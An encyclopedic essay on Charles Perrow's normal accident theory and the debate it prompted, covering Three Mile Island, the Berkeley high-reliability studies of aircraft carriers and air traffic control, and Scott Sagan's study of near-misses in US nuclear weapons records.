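# Charles Perrow's "Normal Accidents" and the reliability debate, 1984 to 1999

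## Perrow's theory and the accidents behind it

*Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* is a 1984 book by the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019). Perrow argued, in what is called normal accident theory, that some technologies, including nuclear power, will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In these technologies, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded with studies of organizations that run hazardous technology and almost never fail. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan used the records of US nuclear weapons to test the two views against each other, and Perrow reviewed the debate in a second edition in 1999.

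"Normal" in the title means inherent in the system, not frequent. Perrow (1999) wrote in the second edition of *Normal Accidents*, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and added that such accidents are uncommon, even rare.

### From a commission paper to a book

Perrow studied organizations at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He had never thought about industrial accidents until a federal commission asked him to help investigate the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, people then routinely blamed accidents on faulty machines or careless operators, and neither seemed a matter for sociology.

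The commission gave Perrow its transcripts. Thirty days later he had a 45-page paper that also covered tanker collisions, aircraft failures and chemical plant explosions. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on the British accident researcher, reprints Perrow's recollection of the method. He called it a "hammer analysis" in which he pounded the transcripts with "a primitive theory about complexity and coupling" that he already had. Three Mile Island is the theory's best-known illustration, but it is a poor test of the theory because Perrow already had it in mind when he read the evidence. He published an article in 1981 and the book in 1984.

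### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor, built by the firm Babcock & Wilcox, had two cooling loops. Water in the primary loop, under high pressure, carried heat away from the core. It passed that heat to a secondary loop, whose water turned to steam and drove the turbine. Piccard (2011), in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a set of course notes that follows the book chapter by chapter, lists four failures in the first thirteen seconds:

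1. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from the equipment that purifies the secondary loop's water. The leak probably triggered a false signal, and the secondary pumps stopped.
2. Emergency pumps started, but against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier and never reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.
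3. The reactor shut itself down, but the fuel went on giving off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve on the primary loop opened, as it should have, and then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel showed the relief valve as closed. The light registered only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of what the core held. Perrow (2001) noted in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that three of the four failures had happened before and that the crew could easily have handled any one of the four if it had occurred alone.

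The operators then made things worse. The high-pressure injection pumps had begun to flood the core with cold water. The operators were also watching the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds half water and half steam. The steam cushions shocks in the pipes, and if the tank fills with water, the next shock can break something. The operators had learned in training never to let it fill. That morning the pressure was falling in the core and rising in the pressurizer, which made no sense to anyone in the room. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, and the readings they had suggested that water covered it. So they cut injection back to about half, and the core began to run dry.

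More than half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. By Perrow's account, all of it could have melted if a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong. Meanwhile, hot metal around the fuel reacted with water to make hydrogen, which later exploded and produced about half the pressure the containment building was designed to withstand.

Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators for the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission blamed everyone, but the operators most. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, disagreed and traced the human errors to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training. Perrow (1981) pointed out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the crew had done what at least some experts had recommended months earlier.

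The same type of relief valve had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. On September 24, 1977, one stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the operators there also saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and cut back injection. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the crew found the faulty valve before the core was damaged.

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. Kelley then wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment against cutting injection too early. Two superiors supported him. The memo went to the customer service division, which did not act on it because some of the company's experts feared that the advice would fill pressurizers with water. One of the superiors kept telephoning for months. Eventually a colleague met the responsible manager at the water cooler and heard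 something like "it's okay, no problem", but could not tell which problem the manager meant. The company sent out the warning after Three Mile Island, by Perrow's count nineteen months after Kelley first wrote.

Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out nearly the whole sequence on paper, including the misleading pressurizer reading and the operators' likely response. The regulator had his report in November 1977 but did not share it. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had considered these matters.

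### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow sorted events first by how far the damage reaches. A plant has parts (a valve), units made of parts (a steam generator), subsystems made of units (the secondary cooling loop) and the whole system. He called a disruption an incident if it stayed within a part or unit, and an accident if it reached a subsystem or the whole system.

Perrow divides accidents into two kinds. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow one another in a sequence that designers anticipated. A system accident, or normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both start with a part failing. They differ in whether the people who designed and ran the system could foresee what followed and understand it as it happened, not in how many people died.

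Perrow thought system accidents were a small minority of accidents. US nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. He estimated that 90 percent described incidents and that 5 or 10 percent of the rest were system accidents, which gives 15 to 30 a year. These figures were guesses rather than counts, but they show how narrow his claim is. In his view, most accidents are component failure accidents that people could prevent.

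### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Its opposite is linear interaction.

One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to fall where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, ran along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. No designer had connected the cargo to the engines. They were just next to each other. Proximity is the first of eight features on Perrow's list:

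| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
| --- | --- |
| Parts and units sit close together | Units stand apart |
| One part serves several others, so that a single event can disable them all (a common-cause failure) | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems stay separate |
| Few substitutes for materials or staff | Easy substitution |
| Feedback loops, some of them unintended | Few feedback loops |
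| Many controls that affect one another | Separate, single-purpose controls |
| Indirect information, as with the relief valve light | Direct readings |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

Why can't engineers simply test for bad combinations? A small sum gives the idea; it is an illustration and not Perrow's own. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and 100 parts make 4,950. Three Mile Island needed four failures at once, and 100 parts make 3,921,225 sets of four. (Operators testified that the real plant had one or two thousand valves alone.)

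The parts in most of those pairs will never affect each other. Perrow estimated roughly that even the systems most prone to system accidents have perhaps 90 percent linear interactions, against 99 percent in safer ones. Applied to 4,950 pairs, those figures give about 500 troublesome pairs in the accident-prone systems and about 50 in the safer ones, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Nuclear operators therefore trained on accidents with one main cause. Adding backup equipment adds parts and therefore pairs, a problem that Sagan later pursued in the nuclear weapons records.

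The second property, tight coupling, is the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method achieves the goal. The system has few spare supplies, equipment or people. Buffers, backups and substitutes exist only where designers built them in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can usually improvise some. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other manufacturers' designs.

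Perrow's theory requires both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity produces unexpected events, and tight coupling takes away the time people might have used to understand them and recover.

### The chart

Perrow put the two properties on the axes of a chart and placed a couple of dozen kinds of system on it. One from each quadrant shows how it works:

- **Complex and tightly coupled: a nuclear plant.** Failures interact unexpectedly and spread fast, so system accidents belong here.
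- **Linear and tightly coupled: a dam.** When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening and may still be unable to stop it. The result can be terrible, but it is a component failure accident.
- **Complex and loosely coupled: a university.** Unexpected interactions happen all the time and people even value them. If a teacher is absent another can step in, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.
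- **Linear and loosely coupled: an assembly line.** A breakdown in the middle does not interact in some strange way with a breakdown near the end.

A system's position on Perrow's chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed narrow routes and rules for keeping aircraft apart. But Perrow placed systems by judgment rather than measurement, so the chart could be criticized as circular.

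### The control dilemma

Perrow doubted that better management alone would make dangerous plants safe, because he thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of management.

A tightly coupled system needs central command, with operators who follow orders and procedures without arguing, because responses have to be immediate and only people at the top can see the state of the whole. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are the only ones likely to make sense of a strange combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual. A dam can rely on central command and a university on local freedom, but a nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so it needs both. "We could not find a way to have both," Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents*. The Berkeley group later reported organizations that seemed to manage it.

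The operators at Three Mile Island damaged the core by following their training on the pressurizer, but a crew that felt free to ignore its training would be dangerous most of the time. Perrow found that risky systems usually erred toward central control, and he worried that people would see more authoritarian organizations as the natural remedy.

### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

If neither equipment nor management can remove the risk, society has to decide which systems to keep, and Perrow drew a second chart for this decision. One axis measured catastrophic potential, from both component failure accidents and system accidents. The other measured the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would pay to get the same benefit another way.

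Perrow argued for abandoning systems with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, a group in which he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict a middle group, including some marine transport and DNA research, because the benefits justify some risk or the alternatives cost more. He would tolerate and improve the rest: chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. Since chemical plants also have system accidents, he was not rejecting technologies solely because they were complex and tightly coupled.

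Perrow's verdict on nuclear power depended heavily on the second axis, the cost of alternatives. In 1981 he noted that nuclear plants made about 12 percent of US electricity while more than twice that capacity stood idle in other plants. He also gave weight to whether the people at risk have some control over it, as operators do but bystanders and future generations do not. At 81 he told IEEE Spectrum that he had changed his mind because nuclear plants could be safer than he had thought and because global warming, which raised the cost of the alternatives, frightened him more.

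### Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger

The book came out early in 1984. That December a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch and the Chernobyl reactor exploded. These disasters bore out Perrow's warnings "perfectly", according to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), and the theory gained credibility.

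Perrow reviewed all three disasters in the afterword to the 1999 edition, and in *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that none was truly a system accident. He judged that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and that all three disasters were clearly avoidable. *Challenger* is the clearest case, because engineers objected to the launch and managers overrode them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had attributed the decision to a culture in which departures from safe practice slowly became routine. Perrow instead saw managers using their power over engineers, and wrote, "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

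So the events that did most for the theory's reputation fit Perrow's belief that organizations do not try very hard to be safe, but they are not evidence for the theory's central claim. Perrow blamed this lack of effort on pressure to produce, investigations that protect the powerful, and arrangements that leave the public to bear the losses from accidents.

After Bhopal and a smaller release from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None became a catastrophe. Perrow drew a new conclusion from this, that killing thousands of people at once is hard. It takes a large quantity of poison, the wrong wind, and people close by in flimsy houses who have no warning and do not know what the gas is. If any one of these is missing, the event may hardly make the news.

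This is a reason not to treat a clean record as proof of safety. If, for illustration, each of those releases had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a disaster like Bhopal, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that all seventeen would pass without a catastrophe.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

With the famous later disasters set aside, Perrow's theory depends heavily on Three Mile Island. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed that example too in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He argued that management failures, above all failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident and a wide range of other disasters. The British sociologist Barry Turner had described disasters in similar terms in 1978, as the end of a long period in which warnings pile up unnoticed. Hopkins added that Perrow wanted to take the blame off front-line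 operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well. In a separate article, *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objected that the theory covers very few accidents, has poorly defined concepts and offers little to policymakers.

Hopkins has a strong case, given the warnings before Three Mile Island. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, a study of how organizations heed warnings, describe the accident as an exact replica of earlier events in Ohio and Switzerland. One engineer had described the interaction in a report and another had seen it happen, so it is hard to call it unforeseeable.

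Perrow had dealt with this point in 1981, twenty years before Hopkins raised it. He wrote that a normal accident comes with "signals which provide warnings only in retrospect". The regulator was receiving some 2,000 reports a year and had no workable way to analyze them. Everyone at Babcock & Wilcox did their job and gave the memo a low priority, which looks wrong only in hindsight. The memo might not have saved the plant anyway, because operators had to know what kind of leak they faced before they could know that the advice applied. Perrow's best evidence came afterwards, when the company issued the new instructions. They proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later, and the company changed them back to something close to the old ones.

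That is a good defense of the operators but a less convincing one of the company. Kelley and two superiors had singled out this danger beforehand and spent months trying to get an answer, so at least to them it stood out without hindsight. Hopkins seems right that the builder could have done better, but Perrow also seems right that this might not have been enough.

Accident reports can add little more to the argument, because investigators study the plants that failed. Perrow complained that when they find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame them, and nobody visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble. To judge whether Kelley's memo should have stood out, one would want to see the equally urgent memos that were not followed by an accident. The reports can also be biased. Perrow's student Leo Tasca compared official findings on four ship collisions with the court records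 and found that in every case the investigators had left out or played down the facts that made the shipowners liable. Perrow had used one of the four in his 1984 book.

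## Field studies of organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s three researchers at Berkeley went to study organizations that seemed bound to have a disaster but had not had one. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine Corps attack pilot, Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist, and Gene Rochlin was a physicist who had turned to international security. Karl Weick, a social psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them.

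Researchers in these field studies called an organization "high-reliability" if it ran hazardous technology under heavy demand with almost no serious failures. Their work led to high-reliability theory, the view that design, training and culture can keep serious accidents extremely rare.

The group presented a few organizations that, by Perrow's theory, should have failed by now, but did not claim to have refuted him. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote that the idea of normal accidents "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory". They listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting Perrow's criteria, though Perrow later decided that neither was a system accident.

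### Watching ordinary work

The group picked three organizations: the federal air traffic control system, the power grid operations of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered Navy carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations found that they faced much the same problems. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later retrospective, that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, because a researcher has to know the basics of a job before writing questions about it. So the team watched the work and learned some of the jobs. Over three years, its members went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work the deck while another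 observed the bridge and a third learned to launch and recover aircraft from the tower. One member tried arranging planes on the model that the crew used for planning, and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

This kind of evidence can reveal what accident reports leave out, such as how often people catch a mistake before it matters. It also depends on the observers' judgment. Perrow accused the group of "going native", meaning that it had grown too close to the people it studied. In a sympathetic history, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) concedes that the group published very little about its methods.

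The carrier article partly supports Perrow. It appeared in a Navy journal, thanked the Navy as a "gracious host" and warned against budget cuts. But it also described the Navy as reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation was already dangerous, which a captive observer would be unlikely to write.

### The carriers' record

The group considered the carriers its hardest case. Air traffic controllers kept aircraft five miles apart and usually stayed in their jobs for years. A carrier crew landed jets on a short, moving deck, and many of its members were about twenty years old and new to the work.

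To stop a landing aircraft, the crew uses cables attached to four engines below the deck, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the hook that catches the cable, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. A typical deployment lasted six to eight months and included 8,000 to 10,000 landings, or 30,000 to 40,000 settings. By April 1987, when the *Enterprise* took its 250,000th landing, its crews had made about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. On the newer *Carl Vinson*, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings.

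Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used this estimate to put the rate at about one in a million settings, roughly the chance of a midair collision on a domestic airline flight.

That is an impressive rate for the fleet, but it makes the *Enterprise*'s clean record weaker evidence than it seems. At one error per million settings, an ordinary ship has a better than one-in-three chance of making a million settings without an error. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time, which would have been the best evidence that the crew's checks worked.

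### Who gives the orders

La Porte and Paula Consolini described three patterns of authority in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). In routine work, people follow rank and standard procedures. When the pace rises, decisions move to whoever has the most relevant experience, whatever their rank. In air traffic control, for example, when a sector (the block of airspace a controller handles) fills with planes, other controllers gather around to watch for trouble and help. In an emergency, people take up duties they have rehearsed.

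The researchers found flight operations on the carriers much more informal than the "constant series of formal orders, salutes, and yes-sirs" they had expected. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flights immediately on seeing danger. Superiors might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often praised them publicly for being right. Officers worked out the next day's flights by arguing with each other, in person and by phone, and a superior decided only when they could not agree.

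The crew also relied heavily on redundancy, meaning duplicate parts, people or checks that can take over when one fails. Up to a dozen people might be listening while the teams set the cables for a landing. The chatter meant nothing to the researchers at first, but they came to see that experienced sailors were hardly following the words and were listening for anything that sounded wrong. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, also drew on flight decks and argued that this careful attention to what others are doing prevents catastrophe.

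A ship has no room for spare departments, so sailors and officers learned jobs besides their own. Some units also ran below capacity so they could take on another unit's work.

Almost the ship's entire crew changed every forty months or so, and about half the officers left each year. The researchers concluded that this turnover did some harm but more good. It made constant training necessary, and newcomers questioned habits that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. Long-serving chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, carried knowledge from ship to ship.

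The best evidence for the value of training came from a carrier that lost two weeks of preparation to a budget cut. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. They judged this by eye and on only one ship, but it is one of the few cases in the study where a supposed cause of safety changed while they were there to observe what happened.

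### An answer to the control dilemma

The aircraft carriers had both central command and local freedom, a combination Perrow had found no way for an organization to achieve. They did this partly by switching between the two as the work changed.

Weick offered a further explanation in his 1987 article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*. An organization can exercise central control through shared assumptions as well as through orders. If it first trains people to agree on what matters, it can then leave them to act alone, and their decisions will still fit together. Weick also thought that a complex system needs a comparably complex group of people to run it, with good communication and responsibility spread among them.

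Three Mile Island is a difficult case for this argument. The operators there shared the assumption that the pressurizer must never fill with water, and they damaged the core by acting on it. Shared training coordinates people well in situations that the trainers foresaw, but system accidents arise in situations they did not foresee.

The sailor's power to halt flights also solves an easier problem than the one Perrow had in mind. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, an engineering critique of both schools, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) pointed out that junior sailors can only decide to stop a landing, which is nearly always safe at sea because there is little other traffic. It may not be safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

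The operators at Three Mile Island had no equivalent of waving off a plane. Being free to act on their own judgment would not have been enough for them to know whether to cut back the cooling water, though someone who could see the state of the whole plant might have known.

### Five habits

Later work paid more attention to how people in these organizations think. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, named five habits, which they called collective mindfulness:

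- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat a near miss as a sign that other parts of the system may be weak too. They suspect that a run of success is making them careless.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They rotate jobs, cross-check each other and hire people with unusual backgrounds, so that somebody will question the obvious explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** They work together to keep an up-to-date picture of the whole operation, because no individual can do it alone.
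- **Commitment to resilience.** They expect some errors to get through, and they prepare to contain the damage and improvise.
- **Deference to expertise.** In a demanding situation, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision. This habit also goes by the name "underspecification of structures".

Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) recount in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that the five habits built on the original Berkeley findings. The habits are therefore a way of interpreting that fieldwork, not independent confirmation of it.

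They are also hard to apply. A company preoccupied with failure would surely have followed up on Kelley's memo, but if it treated every report as a warning, it would still have had to decide which to act on first.

### The conditions for high reliability

The Berkeley researchers did not think any organization could become this reliable by trying harder. In 1993 Rochlin drew up criteria that depend largely on outside pressure. The public must demand both safety and good service, and must notice quickly when either declines. The organization cannot easily trade safety for output, and it cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error might leave no chance to try again.

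Reliability is also expensive. Rochlin and colleagues told the Navy that running its carriers safely required experienced chief petty officers and enough time at sea, and that the cost of these set a minimum budget.

The condition most relevant to Perrow's argument is technical knowledge. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and that their technical processes had become fairly stable. Perrow lists limited understanding as a feature of complex systems. An organization that understands its technology this well lacks one of the main features that make system accidents likely, so its success is weaker evidence against him than it first appears.

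La Porte cautioned in 1996 that the features the group had found might be necessary for high reliability but not sufficient. The group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization and did not set out to give advice. Rochlin disliked the label "high-reliability" because it implied that an organization had met some fixed standard, and he suggested "reliability-seeking" instead. According to Bourrier, companies concerned about their public image later adopted the "high-reliability" label as a mark of excellence.

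### Were these systems tightly coupled?

La Porte and Consolini described their organizations as both complex and tightly coupled, the combination that makes accidents inevitable in Perrow's theory. Leveson and colleagues replied that most of these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled by engineering definitions.

Leveson and colleagues use air traffic control as their main example. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and limited what passes between them. They also kept different kinds of flight apart and left enough room between aircraft for a controller to notice and correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues attribute the system's safety to this built-in slack. They argue that aircraft carriers have slack as well, since in peacetime a crew can usually delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere.

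The objection is convincing for air traffic control. The Berkeley group nearly conceded it in 1987, when it noted that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and that their spacing rules err on the side of safety. Perrow also thought air traffic control had become less tightly coupled.

The argument by Leveson and colleagues is less convincing for the carriers. They wrote that safety on a peacetime carrier has no competing goals, but the fieldwork contradicts this. The ships carried as many aircraft and spare parts as possible to be ready for combat, although a less crowded deck would have been safer. The crew that lost two weeks of training still had to carry out its exercise. The Berkeley researchers did agree that war would change the balance, and they had seen only peacetime operations.

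The group's earlier work offers at least a partial answer to the charge that the organizations it studied were loosely coupled. Roberts had argued in 1990 that organizations counter tight coupling through redundancy, bargaining and a clear division of authority, and counter complexity through constant training, separate functions and direct sources of information. On this account, the organizations themselves created some of the slack that Leveson and colleagues found. For example, two flights in the same airspace can be tightly or loosely coupled depending on the rules for keeping them apart.

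If so, these cases do not refute Perrow's central claim, because they are not clear examples of systems that stayed complex and tightly coupled and ran safely. But they do count against his habit of placing whole industries on a chart, as if technology alone determined how complex and tightly coupled they were. Leveson and colleagues made the same criticism, arguing that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a design and that nuclear plants need not all be alike.

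### Choosing cases for their success

The Berkeley group found constant training and overlapping checks in organizations with good records, but it did not visit organizations that had the same practices and failed. Perrow saw the reverse of this flaw in accident investigations. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still selects its cases by their outcome.

The group wanted to know whether such organizations existed and how they worked, so it made sense to choose cases for their success, and it never meant them to be a representative sample. But to support the further claim that their practices made them safe, one would need to compare them with similar organizations that had worse records.

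Some later researchers compared organizations. Bourrier studied several nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers at some made frequent informal adjustments to the rules while workers at others made very few. She traced the difference to how each plant was organized. Her findings are useful evidence of how organizations shape behavior, but they do not establish which plants were safer. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2023) describes how Diane Vaughan, who had studied the *Challenger* launch decision, later examined air traffic control as a contrasting case that mostly goes right. But space launches and air traffic control differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the difference in outcomes to any one practice.

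A more telling comparison may be between the flight deck and the navigation bridge of one of the Berkeley ships, the *Enterprise*. It ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, not long before the 1987 article appeared. In a note, Rochlin and colleagues suggested that a demanding exercise, which combined parts of two usually separate ones, might have contributed. The bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, where any sailor could halt operations. Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from a similar rule. One grounding cannot prove her right, but it shows that a ship with an excellent record of landing aircraft could still fail at steering.

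Roberts later acknowledged that the group had studied units that did not necessarily represent the larger organizations they belonged to. Pacific Gas and Electric, which the group had chosen for the reliability of its electricity operations, later had a gas pipeline explode at San Bruno, California.

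## Sagan's study of nuclear weapons archives

US nuclear forces appeared to have an excellent safety record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, searched their formerly classified records for disasters that had almost happened, to see whether Perrow's theory or the Berkeley group's described the forces better.

### Opposing predictions

Sagan did not think the high-reliability researchers were naive. In a passage that Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* quotes, he credited them with a plausible belief, that good design and management can make an organization more rational than its individual members. He then worked out where this belief and normal accident theory would lead one to expect different things. UNESP's *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Brazilian course slides on the book, lists the main contrasts:

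| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Duplicate parts and checks make the system safer | They add complexity and can cause accidents |
| Decentralized control | People on the spot respond quickly to surprises | Complexity calls for local freedom, but tight coupling calls for central command |
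| Learning | Trial and error works, with help from simulation | Blame, unreported errors and rewritten histories get in the way |

Sagan looked for situations in which normal accident theory predicted danger, and checked the records for safety problems there.

Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory. No accident had ever set off a nuclear explosion or started a nuclear war, and national leaders badly wanted to keep it that way. The armed forces could also isolate, train and discipline their members more strictly than a chemical company could, and secrecy would hide much of the evidence of any failures. If Sagan found serious problems even in these conditions, he could reasonably expect them in less disciplined organizations. He also warned against taking much comfort from the clean record, since only a few countries had held nuclear weapons, and only for about fifty years.

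Sagan looked for trouble where Perrow's theory predicted it, so his method could show that trouble occurred but not how often the same operations went well. Around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, US bombers on airborne alert flew about 20 million miles without a reported accident.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and put its forces on alert. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, secretly placed nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas, was already scheduled for a test flight. The base launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26 without further orders from Washington, according to a passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons*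 (2010). Senior officials were closely watching the missiles in Cuba and did not know about the launch.

Soviet intelligence might have learned about the warheads and then mistaken the launch for an attack. Sagan returned to the episode in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), his debate with Waltz about whether more nuclear powers would make the world safer, and wrote that nobody in the responsible organizations had thought this risk through. The chance of a misreading was probably small because the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in 1962, not because of anything done at Vandenberg.

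Nothing broke at Vandenberg. The danger came from one group carrying out an alert and another carrying out a test at the same base in the same week. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires failures, so it does not quite cover this case. Leveson and colleagues argue that accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as specified. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated a normal signal from the opening of its legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

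The false alarm at Volk Field, in Wisconsin, fits Perrow's definition better. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. This put other bases on alert. At Volk Field, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots started the engines of interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles. The commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop them.

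In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan said that "many steps" would still have separated the Duluth bear incident from all-out nuclear war. He was more worried about nuclear weapons being in the air, each controlled by a single pilot. One of the pilots recalled that they had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board before.

The Volk Field incident can support both theories. A bear, a wiring mistake and a tense alert combined in a way that nobody had foreseen. But the commander also questioned the alarm, checked it and acted on what he found, which is the behavior the Berkeley researchers had admired on aircraft carriers.

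At the height of the crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. This illustrates Perrow's control dilemma, because the same freedom to improvise that helped one officer keep nuclear-armed planes on the ground gave others the ability to launch nuclear missiles without authorization.

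### Thule and the trouble with backups

In the late 1950s the United States began building large radars to detect missile attacks, including one at Thule, Greenland. The Strategic Air Command planned to launch its bombers on a warning from these radars. But a dead link to Thule could mean either that the equipment had failed or that a Soviet attack had begun.

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) installed sensors at Thule to settle the question by reporting a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command also wanted a check under its own control, so it kept a B-52 circling over the base. The bomber carried nuclear bombs because it belonged to the airborne alert force.

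In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium over a large area (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2016), but there was no nuclear explosion.

If there had been an explosion near the radar, the link could have gone dead, the sensors could have reported a nuclear blast, and the bomber would have stopped answering. These three sources were meant to check one another, but a fire on one plane could have made them all indicate an attack. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had imagined such an accident.

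The circling bomber had already been useful in 1961, however, when the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A B-52 near Thule reached the radar station by radio and reported that no attack had taken place. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* explains that the supposedly separate telephone and telegraph lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

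A hypothetical example shows how much a shared cause like that motor can matter. Suppose each of two backups fails once in 100 trials. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 trials (1/100 × 1/100). But if a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause strikes once in 1,000 trials, and the pair fails about ten times as often as it would if the failures were independent. A third backup exposed to the same cause would hardly help.

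Two backups that fail together once in 1,000 trials are still better than one that fails once in 100. Redundancy makes a system more dangerous only when the extra part adds a new risk, as the bomber did by carrying bombs. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe another case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

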